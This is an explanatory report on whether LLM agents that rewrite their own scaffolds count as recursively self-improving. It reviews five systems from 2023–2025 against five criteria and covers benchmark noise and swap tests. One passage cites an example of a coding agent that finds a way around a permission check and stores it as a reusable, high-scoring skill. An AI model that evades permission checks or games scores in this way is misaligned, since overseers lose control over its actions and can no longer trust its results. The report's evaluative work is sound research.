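# Do agents that rewrite their own code count as recursively self-improving? Five systems from 2023 to 2025 judged against five criteria

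## Scaffolds, agents and the idea of a machine that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself in ways that make it better at improving itself further. The idea dates from the 1960s but remained mostly theoretical for decades because few programs could usefully rewrite their own code. Language models made experiments easier because they can write code. Between October 2023 and May 2025, researchers built five systems in which a language model rewrites the program around it. The papers on these systems link the work to recursive self-improvement, some cautiously and some boldly. Whether the systems count as recursively self-improving depends on which of their parts change and which stay fixed.

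### The model and the program around it

A language model is a network that takes in text and produces text, including code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. In all five systems the weights stay fixed, so the model does not change during an experiment.

An agent that rewrites its own code changes its scaffold, the ordinary program around the model, which includes the prompts, tools, control flow and memory. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. The simplest scaffold sends the task to the model and returns the reply. Another sends it five times, runs each reply on a few pairs of dates with known answers, and returns the one that gets the most right.

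```python
def answer_once(task):
    return model(task)

def answer_five_times(task):
    replies = [model(task) for _ in range(5)]
    return max(replies, key=checks_passed)
```

A model's output is partly random, so the five replies differ. If each has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is right is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. A perfect check would find it. Real gains are smaller, because a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again, and few checks are perfect.

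The same scaffold can help one model a great deal and another hardly at all. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, tested several scaffolds on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Claude Sonnet solved 25.3% when it reasoned step by step and answered once, and 39.3% when the scaffold had it criticise and revise its own attempts. With the same revision loop, the older GPT-3.5 went from 6.0% to 6.7%, which is well within the margin of error. Combining several answers didn't help GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems either (28.0% against 28.2%).

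An agent is a language model together with the scaffold that lets it take actions towards a task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a very simple coding agent, which consists of a model, a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tests, has a separate ranking in which every model uses the same scaffold, so that readers can compare the models alone. The five systems instead keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold.

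### Rewriting the scaffold

The function `answer_five_times` is a few lines of text. A model that can write a working-day counter can also write a new version of this function, such as one that asks twenty times or feeds the failed checks back into the next request. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) formally treats scaffold design as an optimisation problem for a fixed model and a given distribution of tasks. A program that uses a model to improve solutions can therefore work on scaffolds, including its own. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) concludes that the first truly self-improving agents should be coding agents, since agents consist of code.

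Hu and colleagues also argue that a search through code could in principle reach any scaffold, because a general-purpose programming language can express any computable procedure. Earlier automated methods mostly adjusted an agent's prompts and left its workflow alone. The argument is true, but it doesn't ensure that a model will find the good programs among the vastly more numerous bad ones. No scaffold in these experiments alters the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues do envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left that to future work because of the computing cost and added complexity.

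### Scores and held-out tests

To tell whether a rewrite helped, researchers run the new version on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, and it is noisy. An agent that solves half of all tasks of some kind will typically score about 11 percentage points above or below 50% on a sample of 20, simply because of which tasks were drawn.

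This matters more than usual for a system that generates dozens of versions and keeps the best, because the version with the top score is likely to be both good and lucky. Researchers can correct for this with a held-out test, in which they score the chosen version on tasks that played no part in the search. In the ARC experiment, Hu and colleagues guided the search with 20 puzzles and reported results on 60 others, running each agent five times on both sets. Repeating the runs averages out the randomness in the model's replies, and testing on fresh puzzles reveals any version that merely suited the first 20. To find out whether the gain carries over to other kinds of task, researchers need a test drawn from a different source.

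### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

The argument behind recursive self-improvement is older than these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected such machines to design all later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

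The argument depends on a very strong premise, that the machine beats people at everything, which by definition includes design. A weaker system's skill at design has to be established separately, and none of the five systems starts from anything like Good's machine. The argument also leaves open how large each improvement is. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, with gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the process can continue forever but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

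Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave self-improvement a mathematical form. The Gödel machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, is a design for a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. It begins with some ordinary program for acting in its environment, a list of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software (proof searcher included), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

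$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the machine's internal state at time $t_1$, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment, and the switchbit is a single bit that triggers the rewrite. The formula means that utility is higher if the machine makes this rewrite at $t_1$ than if it does not. Once the machine has proved this, it sets the bit and runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

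The right-hand side is the value of leaving the bit at 0 and continuing the search, so it already includes the value of every better rewrite the search might find later. The machine therefore makes a rewrite only if doing so now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given the utility function, consistent axioms and the initial proof searcher. Because $u$ extends over the rest of the machine's life, the proof also covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the same inequality applies to improving the task solver, the improver and whatever improves the improver.

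Some of these proofs should be easy, because the machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, not calculate either side. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the machine runs for a long time, the rewrite will clearly save more time than it takes to make. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some useful rewrites. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass over rewrites whose proofs exist but take more time or memory to find than it has.

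### From proofs to tests

That last limitation applies to nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding tools to a coding agent. Even when a tool seems obviously useful, such as a code search or a test runner, its effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

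Schmidhuber anticipated a version of this objection, that formal proof makes little sense in an uncertain world, and answered that one can add the axioms of probability and prove statements about expected reward. This is logically sound, but someone would have to write down a probability distribution over the software problems the agent will meet, along with premises strong enough to derive how a network with billions of weights responds to a reworded prompt. Nobody knows how to do that. A stronger theorem prover would not help much, because it would still need those premises.

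So the later systems rely on tests. They make a change, score the new version on a benchmark and use the score to decide what to do next. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed current self-modifying systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and found that all of them had replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical estimates. Schmidhuber had meant proofs to replace slow tests, because an agent that learns over a single lifetime could use up all of it on one thorough trial of one program. His earlier success-story algorithm was empirical, and periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward.

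Moving from proofs to tests gives up certainty and also narrows which consequences of a rewrite are considered. Schmidhuber's inequality covers all of them, including later rewrites, and the success-story algorithm waited to see some of them. A benchmark run measures how well the new version does on a set of tasks today. Its score indicates whether that version will also be better at producing its successors only if the two skills go together. Zhang and colleagues state this as a key assumption for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and much of the case for calling such systems recursive depends on it.

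### The five systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman and colleagues, October 2023) takes a short program that improves other programs and gives it its own source code to improve. Meta Agent Search (Hu and colleagues, August 2024) has a fixed designer, the part of a system that writes the next version, which programs a series of new agents and consults a growing record of earlier attempts. Gödel Agent (Yin, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) edits its own code in the computer's memory while that code is running. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns and colleagues, April 2025), the best version so far edits the agent's codebase to make the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) keeps an archive of earlier versions and their scores, so new versions can descend from weaker ones as well as from the current best.

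Two of the five systems have Gödel in their names, but neither proves anything about its rewrites. A rising score is not enough to judge any of the five, so this report uses five criteria: meta-level change, persistence, generality, autonomy and sustained returns.

### The benchmarks that recur

The two systems from 2025 work mainly on software. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a real GitHub issue, and must produce a patch that resolves it, according to Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The benchmark has 500 such problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers checking each one, to remove the faulty ones.

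They missed some. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, a later audit of 138 problems that a strong model, o3, had failed to solve consistently found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. Flaws on this scale make comparisons between agents near the top of the range unreliable. They affect the 2025 results much less, because the self-editing agents rose from around 20% to around 50%.

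Polyglot consists of 225 difficult exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model on the public leaderboard gets two attempts and sees the test results after the first. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and showed no test results, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. They chose Polyglot partly because it is less well known than SWE-bench, whose problems are probably in the models' training data.

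Meta Agent Search and Gödel Agent share a set of question-answering benchmarks. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages. DROP tests reading comprehension with questions about a passage, many of which require counting or arithmetic. Its F1 score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

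A scaffold can raise scores much more on some of these benchmarks than on others. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the seven hand-written scaffolds that Hu and colleagues compared scored from 23.8% to 39.0% on MGSM, but only from 26.9% to 31.6% on GPQA, not far above guessing. Their explanation is that GPT-3.5 knows enough to solve the mathematics problems and mostly makes mistakes in the working, which a good scaffold can catch, but often lacks the knowledge to answer the science questions.

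## Five criteria and the evidence each requires

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a recursively self-improving system as one that "gets better at getting better". Most writers would accept that phrase but add different demands. Some require only that a program revise the part of itself that writes revisions. Others also require it to do this without people, across every kind of task, or with no sign of slowing down. The five criteria separate these demands because a system can satisfy one and fail another.

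A reader can mostly judge persistence, meta-level change and autonomy from a system's code and an honest account of the experiment, because these criteria concern the system's design. Generality and sustained returns concern what the rewriting achieves, so only experiments can show whether a system meets them.

### Persistence, meta-level change and autonomy

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare self-improving systems along three structural dimensions. Persistence is how long an update continues to have effects. Mutable scope is what the system can modify, from a single answer up to the procedure that produces updates. Loop closure is how much of the work the system does without outside intervention, including generating tasks, getting feedback, and proposing, selecting and committing changes. A system can be high on one dimension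 and low on another. Gong and colleagues use "recursive development" only for systems that modify the procedures behind their future updates, and they note that many current systems keep their changes without modifying those procedures.

The persistence criterion requires the system to keep a change that affects both later tasks and later rounds. An agent that criticises and revises its answer to one puzzle, then starts the next with its program unchanged, has improved only that answer. Gong and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work. Only the second agent's change persists, and it makes the agent worse, so persistence alone does not show progress. The simplest check is to restart the system and see whether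 the change remains. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes adaptation within one task, which a reset erases, from gains that reappear in later independent attempts.

Meta-level change corresponds to mutable scope at its widest. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, writes one round of improvement as

$$\mathcal{A}' = \mathcal{I}(\mathcal{A}, D, B)$$

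where the improvement operator $\mathcal{I}$ takes an agent $\mathcal{A}$, its recorded experience $D$ and a budget $B$, and returns a new agent $\mathcal{A}'$. The process is recursive when accepted changes alter $\mathcal{I}$ itself, or the range of changes it can reach, and so alter which candidates come later. Running a fixed "reflect on your work" prompt again and again doesn't qualify. In the five systems $\mathcal{I}$ is the designer, together with the rules for running it. The criterion is that the system rewrites its designer and that the rewritten designer then makes later changes.

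It is harder to judge whether an edit changes the designer when the same program performs the tasks and writes its own next version. Every edit a coding agent makes to its own codebase formally changes the designer, but an edit that helps with benchmark tasks may play no part in writing the next version. Gong and colleagues raise this problem about the Self-Improving Coding Agent. It clearly keeps changes to its own orchestration code, but they count this as recursive development only if those changes affect how it makes later updates.

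A rewritten designer can also satisfy the meta-level change criterion while being worse than the old one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) reports that Duan and colleagues divide the highest level of self-improvement into a structural and an effective version. In the structural version, a system inherits and reuses changes to its own improvement mechanism. In the effective version, independent tests show that those changes yield better successors for a comparable budget. Meta-level change is the structural property. The sustained returns criterion covers how good the new designer is.

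Autonomy includes everything that Gong and colleagues call loop closure, plus setting goals and rules. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a language model report that also rates how far AI can take over research and development, separates its two highest levels by who sets the objectives. At level four, an AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people define. At level five, it also identifies the objectives. Only one of the 99 ratings reached level five. A benchmark is an objective that people define, so a system that does all the proposing, testing and selecting but works towards someone else's benchmark is partly autonomous.

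Human repairs count too, but they are easy to overlook because a plot of accepted changes doesn't show them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems. In one study, a robot's control software went through 123 rounds of revision, and people repaired the surrounding program about twice for every skill change that the loop accepted.

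### Generality and sustained returns

According to Yampolskiy, generality matters because a general-purpose program may gain in one area and lose in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is better. A program with one job plainly improves when it does that job faster or with fewer errors. To test generality, researchers can run the frozen final agent on tasks from a different source, and they can also put a different model inside its scaffold.

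Gains on the tasks used in a system's search can shrink or nearly vanish on other tasks. Chen and colleagues describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, a 2026 system whose accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search. The same frozen scaffold gained much less on two other programming benchmarks, 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. In another study, the variant with the highest score on the search tasks, 92.8, averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar ones, within a point of the scaffold that had never evolved. The claims in papers are often broader than their tests support. Chen and colleagues recorded such a gap in 30% of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, and in 55% of a smaller sample that people checked by hand.

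Yampolskiy has the strictest standard for sustained returns. He says a truly recursive system avoids diminishing returns, and its improvements become more substantial over time. He contrasts this with a program that optimises other programs for speed and then optimises its own source code. Such a program might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition for compounding as a ratio:

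$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in research ability raises the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a small step forward makes later research 6% more productive after losses, but harder remaining problems cut productivity by 10%, the ratio is 0.6 and the effect of the step shrinks over successive cycles. If the ratio is above 1, the effect grows. In Burtsev's basic model, extra computing power or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for compounding. The ratio can also start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out, so a claim of sustained returns needs a stated number of rounds.

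The sustained-returns criterion is milder than Yampolskiy's standard. It requires that later rounds keep producing gains because of earlier rounds, and that these gains not fade out during the test. They may shrink somewhat, especially near the top of a benchmark, where few unsolved tasks remain.

Lu distinguishes autonomy (who selects and carries out the revisions), practical effectiveness (what the revisions achieve under controlled conditions), and computational reach (which yes-or-no problems a system could in principle answer correctly for every input). Lu proves that self-rewriting alone never extends computational reach, so reach cannot serve as a criterion. One fixed program can simulate the whole sequence of rewrites step by step, treating each new version as data, including each new version of the designer. Anything the final version can decide was therefore already computable from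 the resources available at the start.

The theorem does not limit useful progress. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores answers in a growing table, so it can answer more and more questions quickly while its reach stays the same. A test of reach could not distinguish between systems, because every self-rewriting program would fail it. Lu also points out that an unchanged program can gain reach when someone connects it to a more powerful resource. Similarly, an agent may score higher on a benchmark because it switched to a stronger language model, or made more calls to the same one, without having become any better at improving itself.

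### Why a rising score does not prove that the designer improved

Imagine a designer that never changes. In each round it closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's current score and 100%. The agent starts at 20%, so the first gap is 80 points and the first gain is 8. The second gap is 72 points and the gain is 7.2. After $n$ rounds the score is

$$s_n = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

which comes to about 72% after ten rounds. The agent has more than tripled its score through automatic rewriting, each version built on the last, and the designer is exactly as good as it was at the start.

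The opposite error is also possible, because the curve can flatten while the designer improves. Suppose the designer closes 10% of the remaining gap per round at first, but 15% by the time the agent reaches 72%. Its next gain is about 4 points, half of what the original designer gained in round one, because the remaining gap is much smaller.

In both cases the agent and its designer change together, and the score reflects both. Let $g(s, I)$ be the expected gain on held-out tasks when designer $I$ works on agent $s$ with a fixed budget. A run measures $g(s_0, I_0)$, then $g(s_1, I_1)$, and so on. The claim that the designer improved is a claim about one and the same agent:

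$$g(s, I_{\text{late}}) > g(s, I_{\text{early}})$$

An ordinary run never measures both sides of this inequality. Chen and colleagues prove that if the agent's state determines which designer works on it, the results of any number of runs, however long, are equally consistent with a designer that makes no difference.

Researchers can test whether the designer has improved by giving the first and latest versions identical copies of the same starting agent and the same budget, then comparing the resulting agents on fresh tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. In the example, each designer would get the 20% agent for one round. If the designer never changed, both versions would produce an agent that scores 28%. If it improved as described, the latest version would produce one that scores 32%.

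The early and late designers must start from identical agents, because agents with equal scores can differ in how easily they are improved. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents that both score zero, where any designer can raise agent A to 0.1 and agent B to 0.8, perhaps because B has one broken tool and is otherwise sound. If the early designer starts from A and the late one from B, the late designer looks better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. The designers must also have the same computing budget, since two designers that make the same number of proposals can still use very different amounts. When the designer and the task agent are a single program, the test still works if the latest version edits one copy of the first version's code and the first version edits another.

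Researchers have run this test, with different results. Chen and colleagues report a 2026 experiment on a system called MetaRSI in which the original designer added 4.9 points to one copy of a released system and the updated designer added 7.2 to another. In a test of AIDE², an agent the system had discovered and one people had engineered each served as designer in three runs from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was the better designer.

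Of the 90 studies of self-described recursive self-improvement, 26 claimed a better designer. Of those, 23 made some form of comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later designer from identical starts on a matched budget. Among 20 well-known works in the field that Chen and colleagues also examined, only the Self-Taught Optimizer had such a test. A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice, once with a designer that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the designer change improves results over a run. But the two runs soon produce different agents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the designer's skill. Later work introduced the improvement@k measure, which scores that skill separately.

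### Noise and the luck of the best score

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the tests are small. If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and it attempts $N$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points on 50 tasks and 3.5 on 200, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. When two agents take separate samples of 50, the standard error of the difference between them is about 10 points. In the swap test, researchers would need roughly 1,000 tasks per agent for the expected difference between the 28% agent and the 32% agent to reach two standard errors. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces that number, because neither can then get an easier set.

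Testing on more tasks does not reduce the effect of chance on the rewriting itself. The same designer, run twice and starting both times from the same agent, may find a good change once and miss it the other time. Measuring how often the full loop succeeds requires running it repeatedly, and only 20 of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more such runs.

Choosing the best of many agents makes matters worse. Suppose a system generates 80 agents, every one with a true success rate of 40%, and scores each on 50 tasks. The standard error is 6.9 points. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will score about

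$$40 + 2.4 \times 6.9 \approx 57\%$$

by luck alone. With 200 tasks each, the best would score about 48%. On fresh tasks, the expected score of the winner is 40% in either case.

Chen and colleagues work through an example of such a loop. It scores a starting agent and 99 rewrites, none of them any better, and accepts a rewrite whenever its score beats the current best. The $i$-th score is the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted rewrites is $\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{100}$, or about 4.2. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, the recorded score rises by about 17 points on average. A plot of the run would show several apparent improvements separated by plateaus, even though true performance had not changed.

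This calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent. In practice, a system often scores all its agents on the same tasks, so they share some of their luck and the inflation is smaller. The effect still appears in experiments. In a study of a system called Athanor, which Chen and colleagues cite, researchers re-evaluated 23 winning candidates. The original score was higher than the average of the later scores for 19 of them. If the original scores had been unbiased, this would have happened for about half.

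### What earns each verdict

The table gives the observations that decide between three of the four verdicts. The fourth, "not tested", applies when nobody has made the deciding observation, and it does not imply that the system fails the criterion. An inconclusive experiment counts as a test, but it can support a verdict no higher than "partly met".

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
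| Meta-level change | The system rewrites its designer, and the rewritten designer makes later changes | The system can rewrite only part of its designer, or seldom uses the rewritten one | The designer stays as people wrote it |
| Persistence | Changes survive a restart and shape later tasks and later rounds | Changes reach later tasks or later rounds but not both, or vanish when the program stops | The system discards each change after the task |
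| Generality | The frozen agent keeps a clear advantage on other benchmarks, including some outside the domain of the search | The advantage carries over to fresh tasks or other models, but only within that domain | The advantage disappears on fresh tasks |
| Autonomy | The system proposes, tests and selects changes, and also sets the goals and rules | The system proposes, tests and selects within goals and rules that people set | People propose or select the changes |
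| Sustained returns | Held-out scores rise through repeated runs, and a swap test favours the later designer | Held-out gains build over several rounds, but they level off, come from one run or lack a favourable swap test | Gains stop after the first rounds, or fresh starts on the same budget do as well |

### Which criteria are necessary

The answer depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement, which is disputed. Yang requires meta-level change and enough persistence for the altered designer to produce later candidates, but not autonomy or generality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the process by whether improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, which makes sustained returns necessary. No single program has to rewrite itself under this definition, since a research operation of people, AI agents and automated tests could also meet it. The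 paper treats autonomy as the mark of a stronger form of the process. Burtsev also allows human researchers inside the system.

Yampolskiy's stricter definition requires meta-level change, sustained returns and open-ended improvement. He classes teams of people and AI as indirect recursive improvement, and doubts that "self-improvement" is the right word while the people themselves stay the same. In their review of self-modifying systems, Zhang and colleagues adopt the strong form of his definition and find that no deployed system has convincingly met it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI helping with its own research and development, and adds full autonomy and a wide range of capabilities when it discusses explosive growth.

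The most demanding definition comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which calls a process open-ended recursive self-improvement only if it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. The paper classes anything that improves against a fixed benchmark as "bounded self-refinement", however thoroughly it rewrites its own code. This definition makes the goal-setting part of autonomy necessary, but without a fixed standard it is very hard to show that the changes are improvements.

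The same disagreement appears in public debate. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AI's help to researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this was not the same as a system updating its own code with complete autonomy. A researcher who spoke to Der Spiegel (2026) declined to call current systems genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Altman applied something like the broad definition, while the researcher treated autonomy as necessary.

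A program that rewrites itself must at least show persistence and meta-level change to count as recursively self-improving. Each round needs persistent changes from earlier rounds to build on, and the process is ordinary optimisation by a fixed designer if there is no meta-level change. The larger claim that the system gets better at improving itself also requires sustained returns. Generality and autonomy determine how closely the system resembles the machine Good described. None of the definitions excludes a system merely because its language model stays fixed, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against treating frozen weights as sufficient evidence that gains must level off.

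## October 2023: the Self-Taught Optimizer applies an improver to itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is the oldest of the five systems and consists of little besides a designer. It starts from a short Python program, which Zelikman and colleagues call an improver, that uses a language model to write a better version of any program it is given. They gave the improver its own source code to improve, then did the same with each new improver for several rounds.

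### How STOP scores an improver

An improver needs a program to work on and a way to tell better versions from worse ones. In STOP, a task supplies both. It is a pair $(u, s)$, where $s$ is the source code of a starting program and the utility $u$ is a function that scores any program. The utility comes with a text description, usually its own source code, for the language model to read. Given a task and a language model $L$, an improver $I$ returns a new program

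$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

which ideally scores much higher than $s$.

People wrote the first version, the seed improver $I_0$, and deliberately kept it simple. It puts the starting program and a description of the utility into a prompt, tells the model to be creative, collects several candidate programs, scores each with $u$ and returns the best. It works much like a scaffold that samples five answers and keeps the one that passes the most checks.

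To rate an improver, Zelikman and colleagues run it on a collection $D$ of $n$ tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns. They call this average the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

Suppose an improver receives a program that is right half the time, and in five attempts it returns programs that are right 60%, 65%, 70%, 70% and 85% of the time. Its meta-utility is the average, 70%. Meta-utility measures how well a program improves other programs, which is much closer to the ability that matters for recursive self-improvement than the task-solving ability measured by a benchmark score.

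An improver is itself a program, and $\hat{u}$ is a function that scores such programs, so the pair $(\hat{u}, I)$ is a task like any other. STOP applies the current improver to it:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The symbol $I_{t-1}$ appears twice on the right because the same program does the rewriting and supplies the code to rewrite.

### One round, step by step

In the first round, the seed improver builds a prompt from its own source code and a description of the meta-utility, and GPT-4 replies with several rewritten improvers. The seed scores each one by calling $\hat{u}$, which runs the rewritten improver on a task five times and averages the results. In each trial, the rewritten improver sends its own prompts to GPT-4, receives candidate task programs, scores them and returns one. The seed returns the rewritten improver with the highest average, which becomes $I_1$.

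In the second round, $I_1$ does the same to its own code, using whatever search method GPT-4 wrote into it, and the seed is no longer used.

This nesting requires many model calls. One version of the scoring code allows 25 calls to $\hat{u}$ per round, five trials per call and up to 25 model replies per trial, or up to 3,125 replies per round. Zelikman and colleagues report a similar figure of about 3,000 GPT-4 calls for each round of each run. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time and cannot go back to an earlier one, so a bad rewrite can spoil all the rounds after it.

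The prompt describes $\hat{u}$ to GPT-4 as an average score over tasks but leaves out the tasks themselves, so GPT-4 can't tailor an improver to them. Selection could still favour an improver that happens to suit only those tasks, because $\hat{u}$ scores every candidate on them.

### The parity experiment

The main experiment used a single problem, learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, but about 5% of the labels are wrong. The program has to work out which positions count and then predict the labels of 20 new strings, which guessing would get right half the time on average.

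Computer scientists believe this problem is intractable for long strings. But with ten bits there are only 1,024 possible sets of positions, so a program can try them all and keep the one that matches the most labels. The correct set will match about 95 of the 100 labels and most wrong ones about 50, so a well-written program can be right nearly every time, which left the improvers plenty of room to do better.

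Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 new parity problems. The seed improver scored about 61%. The mean score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, though individual runs did not necessarily improve in every round. Two baselines scored 57.7% and 64.2%, so an improver had to gain about three points over the seed to match the better baseline.

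The experiment has the form of a swap test, because early and late improvers all start from the same parity program and work under the same limits. Chen and colleagues examined 20 well-known works, and by their coding only STOP combines test problems unused in selection, scores across rounds and repeated runs of the full loop. They found one important control only partly in place, because no baseline had exactly the same computing budget as the search. The results therefore don't rule out that GPT-4 could have done as well by using those thousands of calls for plain sampling.

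### What GPT-4 wrote, and what weaker models wrote

The improvers GPT-4 wrote mostly used established optimisation methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best attempts and extends them. Others used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program early on to avoid getting stuck, or genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate programs. Many of the genetic algorithms had little chance of working because they mutated code by changing random characters. The better ones used the language model to make the changes. This version of GPT-4 was trained on data only up to 2021, before most comparable scaffolds were published, so it was probably adapting older ideas.

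GPT-3.5's seed score of 65% was higher than GPT-4's. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that GPT-4 often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand epochs. But over 25 runs with GPT-3.5, the mean score fell, and only three runs (12%) gained 3% or more.

Some of GPT-3.5's improvers replaced text at random, with a small probability for each line. A short parity program often still works after these changes, but an improver is longer and more likely to break, so an improver could leave the parity program working and then break its own code in the next round. Other improvers returned their input unchanged by mistake. When most of the alternatives did damage, these improvers scored best, so STOP selected one of them and could not improve any further.

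Mixtral, an open-weight model, was poor at improving parity programs. Its scores fell more gradually than GPT-3.5's, partly because many of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

### Five new tasks

To see whether the gains were specific to noisy parity, Zelikman and colleagues froze one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and ran it on five other problems. The first, string grid distance, comes from a programming competition. In the quadratic assignment problem, a program assigns facilities to locations, and this version also accounts for preferences. In 3-SAT, it looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. In Maxcut, it divides a network into two groups so that the connections between them have as much total weight as possible. The last problem is parity with correct labels.

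| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (cut weight) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five problems. The researchers had picked it for its parity score, so any luck in that score shouldn't inflate its results on the other problems. But the results cover a single improver and have no error estimates, and the 1.5-point gain on quadratic assignment could easily be noise. The 54-point gain on 3-SAT is much harder to attribute to noise.

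Some of the improver's advantage over the seed may come simply from drawing more candidates. The seed requests one batch, while the improver requests a batch at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's replies are) and returns the best candidate overall. It never revises its own candidates. One line recalculates the temperatures from the scores, but it has no effect because the Python loop continues to use the original list. Making fuller use of the same allowance is a legitimate improvement, but a person could have made it by editing a line or two.

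### Better at improving programs, or at improving improvers?

Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at optimising task code without getting better at optimising itself. STOP selects $I_t$ based on the parity programs it writes, then uses it to write the next improver. They expected the two skills to go together because both involve making code score higher, but some GPT-3.5 improvers left parity programs intact and damaged their own code.

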